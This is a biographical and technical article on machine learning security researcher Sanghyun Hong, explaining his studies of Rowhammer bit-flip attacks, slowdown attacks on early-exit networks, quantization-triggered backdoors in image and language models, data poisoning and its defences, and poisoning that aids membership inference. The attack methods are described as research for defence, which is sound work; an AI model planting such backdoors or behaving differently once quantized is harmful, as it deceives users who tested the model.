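# Sanghyun Hong: career and research in machine learning security

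## Education, posts, awards and laboratory

Sanghyun Hong is an assistant professor of computer science at Oregon State University. His university profile, *Sanghyun Hong*, describes him as an "AI-hacker". He studies the security and privacy of machine learning: how attackers can cause trained models to make mistakes, what private information outsiders can learn from them, and which defences work. Much of his work concerns how models run on physical machines, including the effects of memory faults and the use of versions small enough to fit on a phone. Since about 2024, he has increasingly studied the large language models behind chatbots.

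Two other researchers publish under the same name, one at Ford Motor Company and one in industrial engineering at Ajou University in South Korea. The safest starting point for finding his papers is therefore *Sanghyun Hong 0001*, his entry in dblp, a widely used computer science bibliography that lists the three separately. A longer list, *Sanghyun Hong* on the csauthors site, runs to April 2026 and has at least 64 entries. The number of distinct works is somewhat lower because a few papers appear as both a preprint and a published version. The list also includes his thesis and a greeting from the chairs of a workshop.

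### Weights, attacks and threat models

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. Those numbers are the weights: the stored numbers, set by training, that determine what the network computes. If $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, then $f_\theta(x)$ is the network's output for an input $x$, such as a photograph or a sentence. Training looks for weights that keep the total error small over a set of examples $x_i$ whose right answers $y_i$ the developer already has:

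$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $L$ measures how far an output is from the right answer. Many of the attacks Hong studies interfere with one of the quantities in this formula.

The input is usually the easiest thing for an attacker to reach. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model mishandles it. The attacker leaves the model's weights unchanged and searches for a small change $\delta$, with $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$, such that $f_\theta(x+\delta)$ is no longer the right answer. For photographs, researchers often set the limit $\epsilon$ so low that a person would not notice the change.

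Data poisoning happens earlier, before the model is finished. The attacker adds or alters training data, the pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, to change how the trained model behaves. This can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition. For example, a road-sign classifier might pass all its developer's tests but still classify any stop sign with a particular sticker on it as a speed limit sign. Poisoning is a common way to plant a backdoor, but an attacker can also put one into the weights by hand, as Hong later described in a paper with Nicholas Carlini and Alexey Kurakin.

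None of this means much without a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Someone who can only type questions into a chatbot has very different access from someone who has downloaded the weights or rents space on the same server. An attack that succeeds every time in the laboratory can still matter little if it needs access that no real attacker would have.

Security engineers also classify attacks by whether they defeat integrity, confidentiality or availability. Oregon State University's *Advancing hardware-software codesign for AI-enabled systems* credits Hong with attacks on all three. Integrity means that a system does what it should and that nobody has tampered with its data or results. A memory error that ruins a neural network's accuracy is a failure of integrity. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, including the network's design and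 the data behind it. One way to breach it is membership inference, which uses a model's outputs to work out whether a given record was in its training data. This is serious if the records are a cancer clinic's patient list. Availability means that the system answers when its users need it, so a model that still gives right answers but takes much longer over each one has lost some availability.

### From Seoul to Maryland

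Hong received his bachelor's degree in electrical engineering and computer science from Seoul National University in 2015. Before that, during his military service from 2010 to 2013, he carried out projects with LG Electronics as a lead researcher, according to his homepage from his student years. He then founded a start-up, Openwise, where he was chief technology officer from 2013 to 2015 and supervised research projects with the Samsung Advanced Institute of Technology.

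He then earned a master's degree and a doctorate in computer science at the University of Maryland, College Park. His adviser was Tudor Dumitraș. The university gave him a two-year Dean's Fellowship and a teaching assistantship from 2015, and a summer research fellowship in 2016. In 2017 he received a KSEA-KUSCO scholarship for Korean graduate students in the United States, and in 2018 he placed second and fourth in a research competition for Korean graduate students.

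His early papers range widely. In 2017 he co-wrote *Summoning Demons*, a paper about exploitable bugs in machine learning software, with Dumitraș and others. The same year he published on ways to represent social networks as lists of numbers, and in 2018 on searching knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts stored as links between things. He also worked on cloud security, including a method for inferring from outside a virtual machine what a program inside it is doing. On his student homepage, Hong connected this work to machine learning by explaining that deep learning systems run in the cloud.

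The title of his thesis, *Building Secure and Reliable Deep Learning Systems from a Systems Security Perspective* (2021), reflects the same idea. Someone trained in systems security sees a neural network as a program whose weights sit in memory chips and whose operations leave traces in the processor's cache, the small, fast memory that several programs on one machine may share. The formula above treats a network as pure mathematics, and a researcher can study adversarial examples for years without going beyond that.

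Hong's dissertation research applied two kinds of hardware attack, already known from other settings, to deep learning, according to *Sanghyun Hong*, USENIX's biography for a talk he gave in 2021. Rowhammer attacks rapidly and repeatedly access one row of a memory chip to flip bits in neighbouring rows. Side-channel attacks learn secrets from by-products of a computation, such as its timing or its use of the cache. Hong's Maryland papers on memory errors (2019) and side channels (2020) concern integrity and confidentiality respectively. His later work on slowdown attacks, which make a network spend more computation on an input than it needs, concerns availability. The paper on slowdown attacks earned a spotlight presentation at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2021, which Oregon State University places among the top 3% of submissions.

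He also worked on defences in these years. USENIX credits him with identifying two hidden properties of deep learning that led to them. The first is overthinking, in which a network may reach the right answer partway through its layers but keep computing, sometimes to a worse answer. Measuring it led to a defence against backdoors. The second is gradient-level disparity, a difference between the weight adjustments that poisoned and clean examples produce during training. It led to a defence against data poisoning, the subject of a 2020 paper whose co-authors included Nicolas Papernot.

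Near the end of his doctorate, Hong already held Maryland's Ann G. Wylie Dissertation Fellowship when USENIX, an association for computer systems researchers and engineers, invited him to speak at its security conference Enigma in 2021. He was also a Future Faculty Fellow in Maryland's engineering school and was looking for an academic job. Hong likes to describe Enigma as a "TED Talk for Security". His talk there was "A Sound Mind in a Vulnerable Body: Practical Hardware Attacks on Deep Learning", where "practical" means that the attacker needs only access that somebody could plausibly get. Oregon State University presents the invitation as recognition of his research on hardware attacks.

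### Oregon State and the awards

Hong had joined the School of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science at Oregon State University by 2022, the year he gives on his Oregon State page for the first two undergraduates among his former students. In October 2026 the university still listed him as an assistant professor and noted that he was not accepting new students. He belongs to its research groups in cybersecurity, in artificial intelligence and robotics, and in data science and engineering, according to Oregon State's *Trustworthy and Socially Responsible AI*.

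Hong received two awards in 2022. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, named him a DARPA Riser, a title it gave to early-career researchers. Samsung, whose research institute he had worked with during his start-up years, gave him a Samsung Global Research (GRO) award, part of the company's support for university research. The university's profile lists the name and year of each award but no associated project.

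In 2023 Google chose Hong for its Research Scholar Program, along with five other cybersecurity researchers in the United States. His profile lists the award as a "Google Faculty Research Award". It provided up to $60,000 for a project on the security and privacy risks of releasing compact versions of a company's models to edge devices, and on ways to reduce those risks. Edge devices are phones and other gadgets in users' hands, as opposed to servers in a data centre. The project used Google's own Pixel phone as its example.

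Large commercial models are too big for a phone, so companies make smaller on-device versions. A standard method is quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 32, so that the model is smaller and faster but computes nearly the same thing. An outsider can only send inputs to a model on a server and look at the outputs, but anyone who owns a phone with the on-device version can try to take that version apart, and may learn something useful for attacking the large model too. Hong had already worked on this danger with Carlini and Kurakin. The Google funding was for a broader assessment of it and for defences.

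In an Oregon State University interview about the award, Hong said that cybersecurity "encourages a security mindset", which he described as asking "In what ways could a hacker compromise a system" and what he can do about it. His plan for the Google project is to find new vulnerabilities, work out which factors cause them, and then design defences. He also said he would be happy to release the resulting framework as open source so that other researchers could build on it.

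This partly explains why so many of the titles in Hong's publication list announce an attack. He describes an attack as the first half of a job, meant to show defenders where to look. The second half, building a defence, tends to be harder and does not follow automatically from the first. A researcher can show in one paper that a weakness exists, but a defence has to survive attackers who know about it and adapt. According to the interview, Hong's research on both has been driven since his doctoral years by the question of how well people understand when and why systems such as ChatGPT behave differently from what their users expect.

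### The laboratory and its students

Hong directs the Secure-AI Systems Laboratory at Oregon State. Around the time of the Google award, he described the lab's goal as "Triple Wins" in security, efficiency and robustness. Security involves finding ways to carry out a network's computations safely. Efficiency involves designing hardware and software together so that a model needs fewer resources to run. Robustness connects these two goals by requiring the savings to hold up against an attacker trying to remove them. His slowdown attacks show why he lists robustness separately, since a network that saves time on easy inputs can lose that saving when an attacker feeds it inputs built to look hard.

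On efficiency, he works with Lizhong Chen, an Oregon State colleague who designs hardware accelerators, chips that speed up machine learning. Victor Agostinelli, Hong and Chen wrote LeaPformer, a 2024 paper on linear transformers. The computation these language-processing networks need grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas a standard transformer's grows with the square of the length.

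In 2024 the group had five doctoral students: Derek Lilienthal, David Korotky, Tahmid Prato, Jose Escamilla and Gabriel Ritter. Hong co-supervised Escamilla with Huazheng Wang and Ritter with Rakesh Bobba. The group also had one master's student, Anirudh Kanneganti, and at least six undergraduates. Zachary Coalson had a first-author paper on slowdown attacks against language-processing networks at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, while Hong still listed him as an undergraduate. Another undergraduate, Leo Marchyok, co-authored a 2024 paper on privacy with Carlini, Tom Goldstein and others. Hoang Le, who finished a master's degree in 2023, co-authored a 2022 paper on poisoning and privacy with Florian Tramèr and others.

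Some of the group's support comes from fellowships its students have won. Lilienthal has an award from ARCS Oregon, the local branch of a foundation that supports science students, and ARCS Oregon names Hong as his adviser. He studies the privacy and security of large language models, and says in the ARCS Foundation's *Keeping AI Honest* (2025) that he hopes to advance the safety and security of AI agents. During the first year of his doctorate, he also worked part-time at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, where he builds AI applications for US government agencies. Coalson has held GEM and National Science Foundation fellowships.

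Hong has also published outside security. He has written with Sungbok Shin and Niklas Elmqvist on predicting where people look on a chart, and with Noseong Park and Kookjin Lee on networks that model differential equations. Another paper applies an analysis of neural networks' stability to early warning of tsunamis. Security remains his main subject, but his focus within it has shifted towards language models, which are the subject of three of the four papers on the csauthors list for the first months of 2026. In one of them, *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) train models to keep refusing harmful requests even after an attack has disabled part of the mechanism behind the refusal.

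## Doctoral research: memory errors, slowed networks and quantization

An engineer can delete many of a neural network's weights, or round them all off, and usually lose only a little accuracy. Computer scientists have compared this tolerance to surviving brain damage since 1990, and many methods for making networks smaller or faster depend on it. In his doctoral work and the papers that grew out of it, Hong studied what happens when an attacker chooses the damage.

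### One flipped bit

*Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) measured how flipping a single bit in memory, from 0 to 1 or back, affects 19 image classifiers. The attacker rents a virtual machine on the victim's cloud server, so that both use the same memory chips, and flips bits with Rowhammer. The attacker doesn't change the training data or the inputs. The strongest attacker knows the network's weights and can choose which bit to flip, while the weakest knows nothing about the network and cannot control where the flips land.

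The damage depends on how a computer writes down a number. A 32-bit floating-point weight has one bit for the sign, 8 for an exponent $e$ and 23 for the digits, and its size is the digits times $2^{e-127}$. For 0.5 the exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top bit gives 11111110, which is 254:

$$0.5 = 2^{126-127} \;\longrightarrow\; 2^{254-127} = 2^{127} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{38}$$

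A flip in the last of the 23 digit bits would have changed 0.5 by about 0.00000006. An 8-bit integer has no exponent. Its top bit is worth 128 of the 256 available steps, so one flip moves a weight by at most about half the range.

A weight of $10^{38}$ is so large that the other values the network adds to it barely affect the sum. Flips from 1 to 0 are harmless by comparison, because they shrink a weight that was usually already between −1 and 1. In the five networks where Hong and colleagues counted flips in both directions, every harmful flip went from 0 to 1.

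They called a weight vulnerable if flipping a single bit could reduce the network's accuracy by more than 10% of its original value. For eight small networks that read handwritten digits, they tried every bit of every weight. The same test on one large network would have taken about 942 days, so there they sampled weights and checked only the top exponent bit. In 18 of the 19 networks, between 40% and 51% of the weights were vulnerable. The figure was usually about half because most networks use a function, ReLU, that turns negative values into zero between layers, so a huge negative weight often has no effect. In the remaining network, which used a variant that lets negative values through, 99% of the weights were vulnerable.

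Hong and colleagues simulated the Rowhammer attacks using a database of faults in 12 sets of memory chips. They had first tried real machines but decided that the results would not generalise. An attacker who could control where the victim's data sat in memory had to hammer between 4 and 4,679 rows to find a usable fault, which would take from about one second to 15 minutes at the assumed 200 milliseconds a row. The blind attacker got up to 300 attempts per run and succeeded in an average of 15.6 out of 25 runs per set of chips, ranging from 24 on the chips with the most faults to one on the chips with the fewest. Only 6 of the 300 runs crashed the program, so the victim would often have kept using a damaged classifier without seeing an error message.

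The simulation covered ordinary computer memory, but large networks mostly run on graphics processors, which have their own memory. Researchers have since flipped bits in weights stored in NVIDIA graphics memory, as *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) describes.

Capping the values that pass between layers was one of two changes to the network that helped. In a digit-reading network, training with a cap of 6 reduced the share of vulnerable weights from 50.2% to 1.4%. Adding the same cap to AlexNet, an already trained photograph classifier, reduced the share from 47% to 3% but lowered accuracy from 56.5% to 39.8%. Setting each layer's cap to the largest value seen in normal use preserved accuracy and left 5% of the weights vulnerable.

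The other change is quantization. Storing one digit-reading network's weights as 8-bit integers cut its vulnerable share from 49% to zero and lowered its accuracy only from 99.2% to 99.0%. The test covered one small network and one bit flip at a time, but the arithmetic above gives some reason to expect a similar effect elsewhere.

For networks that keep their 32-bit weights, Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions*, tried to build in the tolerance during training. Hong is a co-author, and Samsung's GRO programme, the source of his 2022 award, paid for part of the work. The idea is to treat the training error as a landscape over all possible weights. At the bottom of a ravine, a small step sideways raises the error a lot; on a wide valley floor it hardly matters. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives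 of the error with respect to the weights, and its trace, the sum of its eigenvalues, measures how sharply the ground curves overall. The method adds this curvature to what training tries to minimise:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \alpha\,\mathrm{Tr}(H), \qquad \mathrm{Tr}(H) = \mathbb{E}\left[v^\top H v\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty and $v$ is a random list of +1s and −1s. The second formula makes the method practical because computing $v^\top H v$ takes only two rounds of differentiation and avoids computing all of $H$, which has an entry for every pair of weights. To keep training stable, the group used only the 50 largest eigenvalues and applied the penalty only when the curvature rose above its earlier level.

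It was not obvious that this would work, because flatness describes the effect of small changes to a network's weights, and flipping an exponent bit can change a weight enormously. Existing methods for flattening the landscape barely helped. On one small network, the best of them reduced the vulnerable share from 48.3% to 47.0%, while Pranto and colleagues reduced it to 38.8%. Across five networks, they reduced it by 6.5 to 12 percentage points.

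They also tested an attacker who keeps flipping the most damaging bit available. The attacker needed 31 flips instead of 13 to reduce one ImageNet classifier to guessing, and 29 instead of 11 for another. This seems the more useful result, because Rowhammer usually yields fewer than 10 to 20 flips on well-protected memory. An attacker who needs only one flip can still choose from at least a third of the weights.

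Training with the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, took about ten times as much computation as usual. Penalising only the last few layers of a larger network reduced this to 1.18 times the usual amount. The method can also be combined with other defences. After 15 random bit flips, the checksum system RADAR restored a normally trained ImageNet network to 60.2% accuracy and a Hessian-trained one to 64.9%.

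### Networks that stop early

A standard network uses the same amount of computation on every input, whether a photograph shows a cat clearly or half hidden. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) attached six small classifiers to a network, at points between 15% and 90% of the full computation, and read a provisional answer from each. This let them measure overthinking, in which a network keeps computing after it has reached a right answer.

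On CIFAR-10, 95% of the test images did not need the whole network, and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, 69% did not. The extra layers could also do harm, since up to half of a network's mistakes were on images that an earlier classifier had got right. In one example, the first classifier identified a banana from its overall shape, but the network's final answer, influenced by the exposed tip, was ice cream.

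The remedy is a multi-exit network. If an internal classifier assigns a class a probability above a threshold $q$, the network returns that class and skips the remaining layers. Early exits cut the average computation by more than half on CIFAR-10 and by more than a quarter on Tiny ImageNet, usually with no loss of accuracy.

Early exits also provided the backdoor defence in Hong's doctoral research. In a network with a planted backdoor, the trigger took effect only in the late layers. The fourth internal classifier was right on 87% of the images containing the trigger, compared with 12% at the final layer. With early exits at $q = 0.8$, the network was right on 84%. Kaya and colleagues tested this defence against one attack, and an attacker who knew about the exits could presumably train a backdoor to act in earlier layers.

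In *A Panda?*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) then designed attacks to remove the computational savings from early exits. They assumed an attacker who can change each pixel value by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, for instance through a compromised camera. They measured the effect with efficacy, a score that is close to 1 when most inputs leave at the earliest exits and 0 when none leaves early.

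Ordinary adversarial examples were no use for this and sometimes made the networks faster. They push a network towards a confident wrong answer, and confidence is what opens an exit. One such attack raised efficacy from 0.77 to 0.85. The slowdown attack, DeepSloth, aims for no answer in particular. It looks for a change $v$ that brings every internal classifier $F_i$ as close as possible to equal probabilities for all $m$ classes:

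$$\min_{\|v\|_\infty \le 0.03} \; \sum_i L\left(F_i(x+v),\; \left(\tfrac{1}{m}, \dots, \tfrac{1}{m}\right)\right)$$

With ten classes, confidence at each exit is then near 10%, so the network doesn't stop early at any of them. On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced a VGG-16 network's efficacy from 0.77 to 0.01 and its accuracy from 88% to 13%. A variant reduced efficacy to 0.02 but kept accuracy at 81%, so a user who looked only at the answers would see little wrong.

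An attack is less worthwhile if it takes more computation than it makes the victim waste, so Hong and colleagues tested a network split between a small device, which ran the part up to the first exit, and the cloud, with a delay of about 11 milliseconds between them. Normally the device handled 95% of CIFAR-10 images alone, and the average delay was 0.5 milliseconds. Under attack, it forwarded 96% of images to the cloud, and the average delay rose to about 11 milliseconds. Each altered image took about 2 milliseconds to make on a graphics processor, so the victim's delay was roughly five times as long as the time the attacker spent.

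Attackers with less access did much less damage. One who had to develop the attack on a substitute network trained on different images lowered efficacy only to 0.63. A single change applied to all images lowered it by 3% to 21%.

The standard defence is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. It raised efficacy under attack to about 0.32, but reduced the computational savings on unaltered images, where efficacy fell from 0.77 to between 0.53 and 0.61 and accuracy fell from 89% to 72%. Training on slowdown examples alone kept efficacy higher, at 0.74 on clean images and 0.44 under attack, but lost protection against ordinary adversarial examples. Hong and colleagues suggested monitoring for users whose inputs fail to exit early unusually often.

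Coalson, Ritter and colleagues (2023) at Oregon State repeated the test on language models in *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown*. A word can't be changed by a small numerical amount such as 0.03, so their attack swaps words for near-synonyms and keeps the swaps that make the exits' predictions least certain. They tried three exit rules on BERT and a related model, both small by today's standards. DeeBERT exits when an internal classifier's prediction is certain enough, PABEE exits when several classifiers in a row agree, and PastFuture also estimates what later exits would predict. On a task that involves judging whether a sentence answers a question, the attack reduced efficacy from 0.35 to 0.10 for DeeBERT, from 0.31 to 0.06 for PABEE and from 0.50 to 0.07 for PastFuture.

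Coalson and colleagues conclude that more complex exit rules are more vulnerable. The absolute drops in efficacy support this, but PastFuture started with higher efficacy. As a share of the original efficacy, the losses on that task were 71%, 81% and 86%, and on a paraphrase task all three were between 70% and 75%. The evidence for the ranking seems weaker than the conclusion suggests.

Adversarial training worked worse here than on images. With the usual PABEE setting, efficacy on clean text fell to 0.04, leaving almost no computational savings for an attacker to remove. Correcting grammar looked more promising, because 84 of 100 highly effective altered texts had a subject and verb that did not agree. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to fix the sentences, the average exit moved from layer 11.5 back to 7.5 on one task and from 9.6 to 7.1 on another. Grammarly's corrections moved it by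 0.1 at most. The ChatGPT test used only 50 texts per task, and the defense seems impractical, since running every input through a large chatbot would take far more computation than BERT's early exits could save.

Later work connects bit flips to slowdowns. *BitHydra* (2025) studies flipping bits as a way to raise the cost of running a large language model.

### Rounding as a trigger

Quantization protected a network against flipped bits. It also changes nearly every weight in the network at once, and whoever trained the network can plan for that. In its simplest form it divides each weight $w$ by a step size $s$, rounds to the nearest whole number and multiplies back:

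$$Q(w) = s \cdot \mathrm{round}(w/s)$$

Quantization with a step of 0.1 rounds a weight of 0.149 to 0.1 and a weight of 0.151 to 0.2, so a difference of 0.002 becomes 0.1. The larger difference between 0.051 and 0.149 disappears, because both become 0.1. A test on the original weights therefore cannot establish how the rounded ones behave. In practice, the step size depends on the number of bits. For weights between −1 and 1, it is about 0.008 with 8 bits and 0.13 with 4 bits.

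These rounding errors mostly cancel out in ordinary networks, but in *Qu-ANTI-zation*, Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021) trained networks in which they do not. Hong was at Oregon State by then, though his Maryland dissertation fellowship still supported part of the work. In the paper's scenario, the attacker knows the training data, controls the weights and supplies the model, but does nothing after handing it over. The victim tests the model, finds that it works well and quantizes it for a smaller device.

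The method turns a standard technique around. Engineers often simulate rounding during training so that a network learns to tolerate it. Hong and colleagues simulated it in order to make the rounded copy fail:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{b} \left(\alpha - L(Q_b(x), y)\right)^2$$

The first term keeps the full-precision network $f$ accurate. The second pushes the error of each quantized copy $Q_b$, for several bit widths $b$, towards a high value $\alpha$. They set $\alpha$ to 5, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 0.7%. Other versions of the second term damage only one class, misclassify one chosen image or install a backdoor. The results for ResNet18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 were:

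| Network and measure | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: accuracy | 93.6% | 93.6% | 84.7% |
| Sabotaged: accuracy | 93.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Backdoored: accuracy | 93.3% | 91.4% | 88.6% |
| Backdoored: attack success rate | 11.3% | 99.2% | 100% |

With ten classes, random guessing gives 10% accuracy. The sabotage is drastic, but anyone who tests the quantized copy will notice it. The backdoor is more serious because even the quantized copy passes an ordinary accuracy test. In VGG-16, however, the backdoor's success rate stayed near 30% at 8 bits and rose to 96% only at 4 bits.

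The defences mostly worked poorly. Three quantization methods designed to reduce rounding errors left the sabotaged network at about 10% accuracy. One of them cut the backdoor's success rate to about 25%, but only with a particular setting on. The introduction describes a fourth method, based on the Hessian, as somewhat resilient, but in the experiment its accuracy at 4 bits was 9%. Adding random noise to the weights restored the sabotaged network's accuracy at 8 bits but not at 4, and had no effect on the backdoor.

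Further training of the whole network did restore accuracy, to 93.4% at 8 bits, and reduced the backdoor's success rate to chance. Retraining only the last layer for a new task was not enough. A student network built this way from a sabotaged network had 20% to 24% accuracy after quantization, compared with 71% at 4 bits for one built from a clean network. Hong and colleagues object that a user with the data and computers for full retraining could train a small model from scratch instead. That is fair for very large models, but their own repair used only a small part of the training data, so it may require fewer resources than they suggest.

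Language models have made the scenario more common. Users now download and quantize them with a single setting, as *AGENTQ* (2026) points out. It credits Egashira and colleagues with showing in 2024 that a language model can pass checks at full precision but misbehave once quantized, and it examines the same problem in agents, which are models that use tools. *Mind the Gap* (2025), which cites Hong's paper, presents an attack on GGUF, a format popular for running models on home computers. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026), compromised translation models never confused friend and foe in the full-precision tests but did so in up to 85% of cases after quantization.

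These attacks do not show that quantization is dangerous in itself. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) cites a systematic study in which 4-bit quantization largely preserved trustworthiness, and notes that known attacks of this kind require control of the original weights or the quantization process. It adds that good scores on harmless tasks can hide the remaining risk.

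Newer defences try to avoid retraining by comparing the full-precision and quantized versions of a model. *ReQOR* (2026) assumes a defender who has both versions and a small set of harmless examples but does not know whether the model is compromised. Because the full-precision version still behaves well, it can serve as the reference for repairing the quantized one. The threats considered are text inserted by the attacker, refusal of harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) subtracts the shift that quantization causes in the weights. It also considers an attacker who knows of this defence and adapts Hong's method by planting extreme weights, which widen the range and so enlarge the rounding step.

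### Efficiency under attack

Hong discussed his quantization and multi-exit work together in an Oregon State University seminar talk, *Great Haste Makes Great Waste*. He argued that most research on efficient networks looks at how quickly they reach correct answers and overlooks weaknesses that can cancel the benefit. He urged his audience to examine efficient methods as an attacker would. His argument is strongest for multi-exit networks, where an attack can eliminate the efficiency gain itself. A quantized model with a backdoor is still small and fast, but its weights differ from the ones its owner tested.

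His "Triple Wins" programme has the same origin. Hu and colleagues had used the phrase in the title of a 2020 paper on multi-exit networks, where the three wins were accuracy, robustness and efficiency. Hong and his co-authors adapted that paper's attacks and adversarial training for their slowdown tests, and found that networks trained to resist attacks that cause wrong answers still lost much of their speed. Hong's version of the goal addresses this gap.

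## Work with Papernot, Carlini and Tramèr: poisoned data and on-device models

An attacker can poison training data without any access to the victim's machine, whereas flipping bits requires sharing that machine. Developers collect training data from many sources, including some they have never checked, and the attacker only has to be one of those sources. Hong began working on data poisoning at Maryland in 2020. He did most of his later work on it with Nicholas Carlini of Google, and some with Florian Tramèr.

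### Poison in the gradients

Training is one small step repeated many thousands of times. At each step, the computer takes some examples and calculates a gradient $g$, a list with one number per weight. Each number is the rate at which the error would grow if that weight grew. The computer then moves all the weights a little the other way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A gradient has a length, written $\|g\|$, and a direction. An example with a long gradient changes the weights a lot.

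Someone who can only add training data can change the finished model only through the gradients computed from that data. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020), Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues searched these gradients for signs that all poisoning attacks share. Their co-authors were Yiğitcan Kaya, Tudor Dumitraș and Nicolas Papernot, who was at the University of Toronto. They laid pictures of coats over pictures of dresses, kept the label "dress", and trained small models on the result. The poisoned pictures produced larger gradients than the clean ones, and the two sets of gradients pointed in opposing directions. In a backdoor test, they used pictures labelled as coats with a white square in the corner. The difference between poisoned and clean gradients was clear at first but faded once the model had learned the square.

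Gradient shaping is their name for any defence that stops an example's gradient from standing out in length or direction. To try the idea, they borrowed DP-SGD, a training method designed for privacy. Its first part is clipping, which sets a maximum length $C$:

$$\bar g = g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g\|}\right)$$

With $C = 1$, the rule multiplies a gradient of length 10 by $\min(1, 1/10) = 0.1$, which shortens it to length 1 without changing its direction. A gradient of length 0.5 stays the same, because $\min(1, 1/0.5) = 1$. Clipping therefore reduces the first example's influence from 20 times the second's to twice the second's.

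Clipping doesn't change a gradient's direction, so DP-SGD also adds a small random number to every entry. This keeps several poisoned examples from pulling the model in exactly the same direction.

The defence did best against an attacker with a single poisoned example. This attacker knows the whole model and slightly alters one training example, leaving its label alone, so that the retrained model gets one chosen target wrong. For a simple model of shopping records, clipping cut the attack success rate from 47% to 9%, and the model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. For pictures of clothing, clipping and noise together cut the rate to zero with a similar loss of accuracy. The defence worked less well on CIFAR-10, where clipping alone cut the rate from 50% to 21% but the model lost 48% of its accuracy. Oddly, adding noise gave the same protection with a loss of only 15%.

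An attacker can overcome clipping with several poisoned examples because their gradients add up. Ten gradients of length 1 that point the same way have a combined length of 10. On the shopping records, the attack's success rate stayed above 94% at every clipping limit, although the attacker needed 5.4 poisoned examples on average instead of 1.1. Heavy noise reduced the success rate to 7%, but the model lost three quarters of its accuracy.

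Some attackers just want to make a model worse at everything. When the group added wrongly labelled pictures equal to 40% of the clean data, clipping reduced the loss of accuracy from 2.8% to 1.1%, though even the larger loss was not much of a threat. A stronger attack by Steinhardt and colleagues reduced accuracy by 17.8% without clipping and by 21.7% with one clipping setting. It used 3,970 copies of a single coat picture, and training fitted the model to those first. Hong and colleagues call this attack unrealistic, which seems fair, since a search for duplicates would find it.

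A later defence cleans the data instead. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, add random noise to every training image and then remove it with a diffusion model, the kind of program that generates pictures out of noise. This also wipes out the attacker's faint changes. They compared it with DP-SGD against Witches' Brew, an attack that succeeded 65% of the time on an undefended CIFAR-10 model with 92% accuracy:

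| Defence | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 4% | 76.0% |
| Diffusion denoising | 9% | 86.5% |
| FrieNDs | 8% | 87.6% |

According to the abstract, denoising gives the best protection and accuracy, but FrieNDs, an earlier defence, was slightly better on both here. Denoising has the advantage of a certificate, a guarantee that poison below a certain strength cannot change a given answer. Calculating the certificate requires a vote among many models, each trained on a separately denoised copy of the data. The group trained 10,000 small models for this.

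People sometimes poison data to protect their own privacy. Fawkes, a program with more than 500,000 downloads, and a similar one called LowKey subtly alter people's photographs before they post them, so that facial recognition models trained on the pictures will fail to recognise them. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong, Carlini and Tramèr, 2021) showed that this gives a false sense of security. Once someone has copied a photograph, its protection can't be improved, so a company can wait for a better model that recognises the person despite the alterations.

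Clipping and denoising both rely on the poison passing through training. An attacker who supplies the finished model can skip that step, as Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) showed in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They edited the weights directly, without needing the training data, and their backdoors worked at least 96% of the time while lowering accuracy by about 3% or less. They expect no complete defence, because an attacker who knows the defence can adapt the edits. They suggest that outside trainers prove cryptographically that they did the agreed computation.

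### Poison that makes a model leak

Poisoning normally makes a model give wrong answers. *Truth Serum* (2022) examined whether it could also make a model reveal more about other people's data. Tramèr, Reza Shokri and Hong proposed the question, and their co-authors were Ayrton San Joaquin, Matthew Jagielski, Carlini and Hoang Le, Hong's master's student.

They began with membership inference, testing whether a model had trained on a record that the attacker already had. The attack works because models tend to be more confident about examples they have seen. Confidence alone is a poor guide, though, since a clear photograph of a ship gets a high score either way. A stronger method uses shadow models, which are imitations that the attacker trains, half of them with the record and half without. The attacker fits a bell curve to each half's errors on the record and compares how well the two curves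 explain the real model's error $\ell$:

$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\ell \mid \text{record in training data})}{p(\ell \mid \text{record not in training data})}$$

A large $\Lambda$ suggests that the record was in the training data. The method works well on unusual records, which change a model noticeably, and badly on typical ones. The attacker adds poison to make a typical record unusual.

The paper explains the idea with a much simpler kind of model, one that labels a picture by a majority vote among the most similar pictures in its training data. Suppose the model counts the labels of the five most similar pictures. The attacker adds four copies of the target, two with the right label and two with a wrong one, plus a near copy with the same wrong label. If the target itself is in the training data, its label is the fifth vote, and the right label wins three to two. If it is missing, the near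 copy's label is counted instead, and the wrong label wins. The attacker can therefore learn whether the target was in the training data by asking the model to label it once.

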